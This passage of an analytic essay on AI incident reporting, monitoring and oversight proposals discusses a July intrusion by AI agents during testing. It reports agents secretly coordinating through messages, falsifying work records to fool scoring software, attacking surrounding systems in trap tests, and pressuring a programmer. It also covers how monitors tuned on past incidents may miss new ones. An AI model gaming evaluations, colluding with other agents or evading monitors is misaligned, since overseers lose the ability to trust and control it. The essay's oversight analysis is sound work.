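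OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The July intrusion gave it a good reason to do so by showing that models can cause harm during testing as well as after release. But a company that changes its limits just as its models reach them may also be treating danger as normal, as NASA did with the shuttle's damaged O-rings. OpenAI could help outsiders judge which is happening by publishing Astra's results under both the old and new thresholds, with its reasons for each change.

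### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could provide some of the cases missing from a company's own records, but they mostly cover harm that has already happened. The table uses the definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare.

| Rule | Harm it covers | Near misses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | None |
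| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a leading model's weights (the numbers that make it work); death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this |
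| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California |

New York's earlier version was narrower. It tied reports to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The California and New York definitions are better for learning about warnings because they include some serious events that hurt nobody. But they would probably have excluded most of what OpenAI saw before July. The agents that left each other messages in May injured nobody, and there is no public evidence that they were deceiving OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. A driverless taxi that stopped just short of deep water would fall outside all three rules.

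The July intrusion is a harder case. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to falsify records of their work, mainly to fool the software that scored the test. It found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. A lawyer could dispute whether scoring software counts as a control and whether the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe.

Companies can voluntarily report near misses that no law covers. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for publishing cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, starting with six from the previous six months. But readers can't tell from six examples how often such behaviour occurs or how often it leads to harm. For that, OpenAI would also have to publish totals, such as how many alerts its staff investigated and how many they dismissed.

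Lawmakers could get the same totals by requiring companies to report each serious event individually and give a yearly count of lesser ones, using fixed definitions. Companies would also be less tempted to report only the cases that make them look careful.

### Monitors tuned on the last incident

When OpenAI searched its old records after the Hugging Face intrusion, it used "the hindsight of our investigation" to improve its monitor's recall, or hit rate, for the kinds of behaviour involved. This was a sensible way to search for more examples of behaviour it already knew about.

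If OpenAI's current monitor includes the same improvements, the company's claim that the monitor would have raised an alert before the July break-in is weak evidence that it will catch the next incident. A monitor improved by studying an incident will probably detect that incident, so its performance on incidents not used to improve it would be better evidence.

OpenAI's planned rules for escalating alerts cover attempts to get around restrictions, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past other companies' security. All three happened in July, and they are reasonable things to watch for because similar agents may well do them again. But the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test caused trouble by inventing people and pressuring a programmer. A monitor trained mainly on incidents involving message boards and stolen passwords might not flag that as dangerous. OpenAI accepts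 that future incidents may look different and says it is working on more general methods.

OpenAI has better evidence for an older system, auto-review, than for its new monitor. Auto-review uses a second model to check actions that need special permission. OpenAI had not used it in the July tests, but when the company later ran it on records from the intrusion, it flagged most of the dangerous actions. Because OpenAI had built auto-review before the intrusion, this was closer to a test on new data. A full assessment would also need to include how often the system flags harmless work.

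OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July test to create traps, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had also used lessons from the intrusion in preparing Astra, so the result is better evidence about a repeat of July than about a new kind of misconduct. The number of tests matters even for a repeat, because a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving.

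Better tests would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not studied. For example, Anthropic and the UK institute could let an independent group run OpenAI's monitor on records of their own incidents. Other specialists could invent new kinds of misconduct and hide them among ordinary records. The designers should not see these cases until they have finished adjusting the monitor. Each case should count as a test only once, because it is no longer new after the designers have used it to improve the monitor.

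Judging the monitor also requires its false-alarm rate, which OpenAI's August summary does not give. Suppose the monitor examines a million harmless runs a week and flags 0.1% of them. If each of the 1,000 false alarms took half an hour to check, staff would need about a dozen people working on them full-time. At a rate of 1%, they would need more than 120. Staff would probably start closing alerts without reading them properly, so even a monitor with an excellent hit rate could prevent very little.

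OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors make mistakes. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, says a flag means someone should review what the agent did, and doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Before Astra's release, OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Yet the same announcement gave refusal rates only for requests the model was supposed to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests in one set of tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so users also need to know how many harmless requests Astra refuses.

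By the end of October, OpenAI was checking its monitors more broadly. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company tests them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. The audits are especially useful because they cover ordinary work, where most alerts should be false, and can also find misconduct the monitors missed.

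In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If they choose their own test cases and publish false alarms as well as successes, their results will be much better evidence than a replay of July.

### A weekly council to join the signs

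A company that follows all this advice will still see only its own alerts. In an Oman Observer article, Jen Easterly proposes that the US government bring together alerts from different companies. Every week, technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

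The council addresses the problem of scattered evidence. Before Pearl Harbor, no single person saw all the evidence, and the OpenAI leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board that other staff had seen. Easterly also wants to put someone in charge of acting on the assessment, which fits Erik Dahl's finding that a precise warning works only if decision-makers are receptive to it.

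The council could have held about six weekly meetings between the first sightings in late May and the break-in on 11 July. But OpenAI's representatives could have mentioned the message board only if they had heard about it themselves. The council also couldn't have discussed Anthropic's January break-in before August, when the company found it. The council would depend on each company having a good log of its own.

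Companies may also be reluctant to tell competitors and officials about their failures. Easterly replies that CISA, the agency she led, persuaded rival technology companies to share sensitive information about threats, although she admits this was hard and imperfect. Classifying the assessments might make companies more willing to talk. But it could also keep the assessments from engineers who would recognise a familiar fault, much as secrecy kept decoded messages from junior analysts in 1941.

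The main difficulty is the question Easterly wants the council to answer: what is the most dangerous plausible story behind the signs? Asking it would help people who too readily assume that all is well. But nearly any collection of odd events has a frightening explanation, and adding detail can make that explanation seem more likely than it is. If the council picked one such story a week and each had a 2% chance of being true, it would be right about once a year and wrong about 51 times.

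Acting on all 52 might still be worthwhile if the responses were modest, such as asking a company to rerun a test. Stopping a company's work each time would be much harder to justify. Officials who had seen dozens of false alarms might also pay less attention to the correct one.

Easterly partly allows for this by asking for evidence for and against each scenario. The council should also have to name the best harmless explanation, such as a badly configured test, and assign a probability to each explanation. For the message board, members might have given 70% to a configuration error, 25% to agents cheating on their tasks and 5% to something worse. They would then have said what they expected to see within a month under each explanation, and chosen the easiest check that could distinguish between them.

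A separate group could score these estimates against what happened, using forecasters' methods, and report the results to the official in charge. It should also score the estimates for weeks when nothing happened. Otherwise people would remember the council for the one dangerous story that came true, without knowing how many others it had told.
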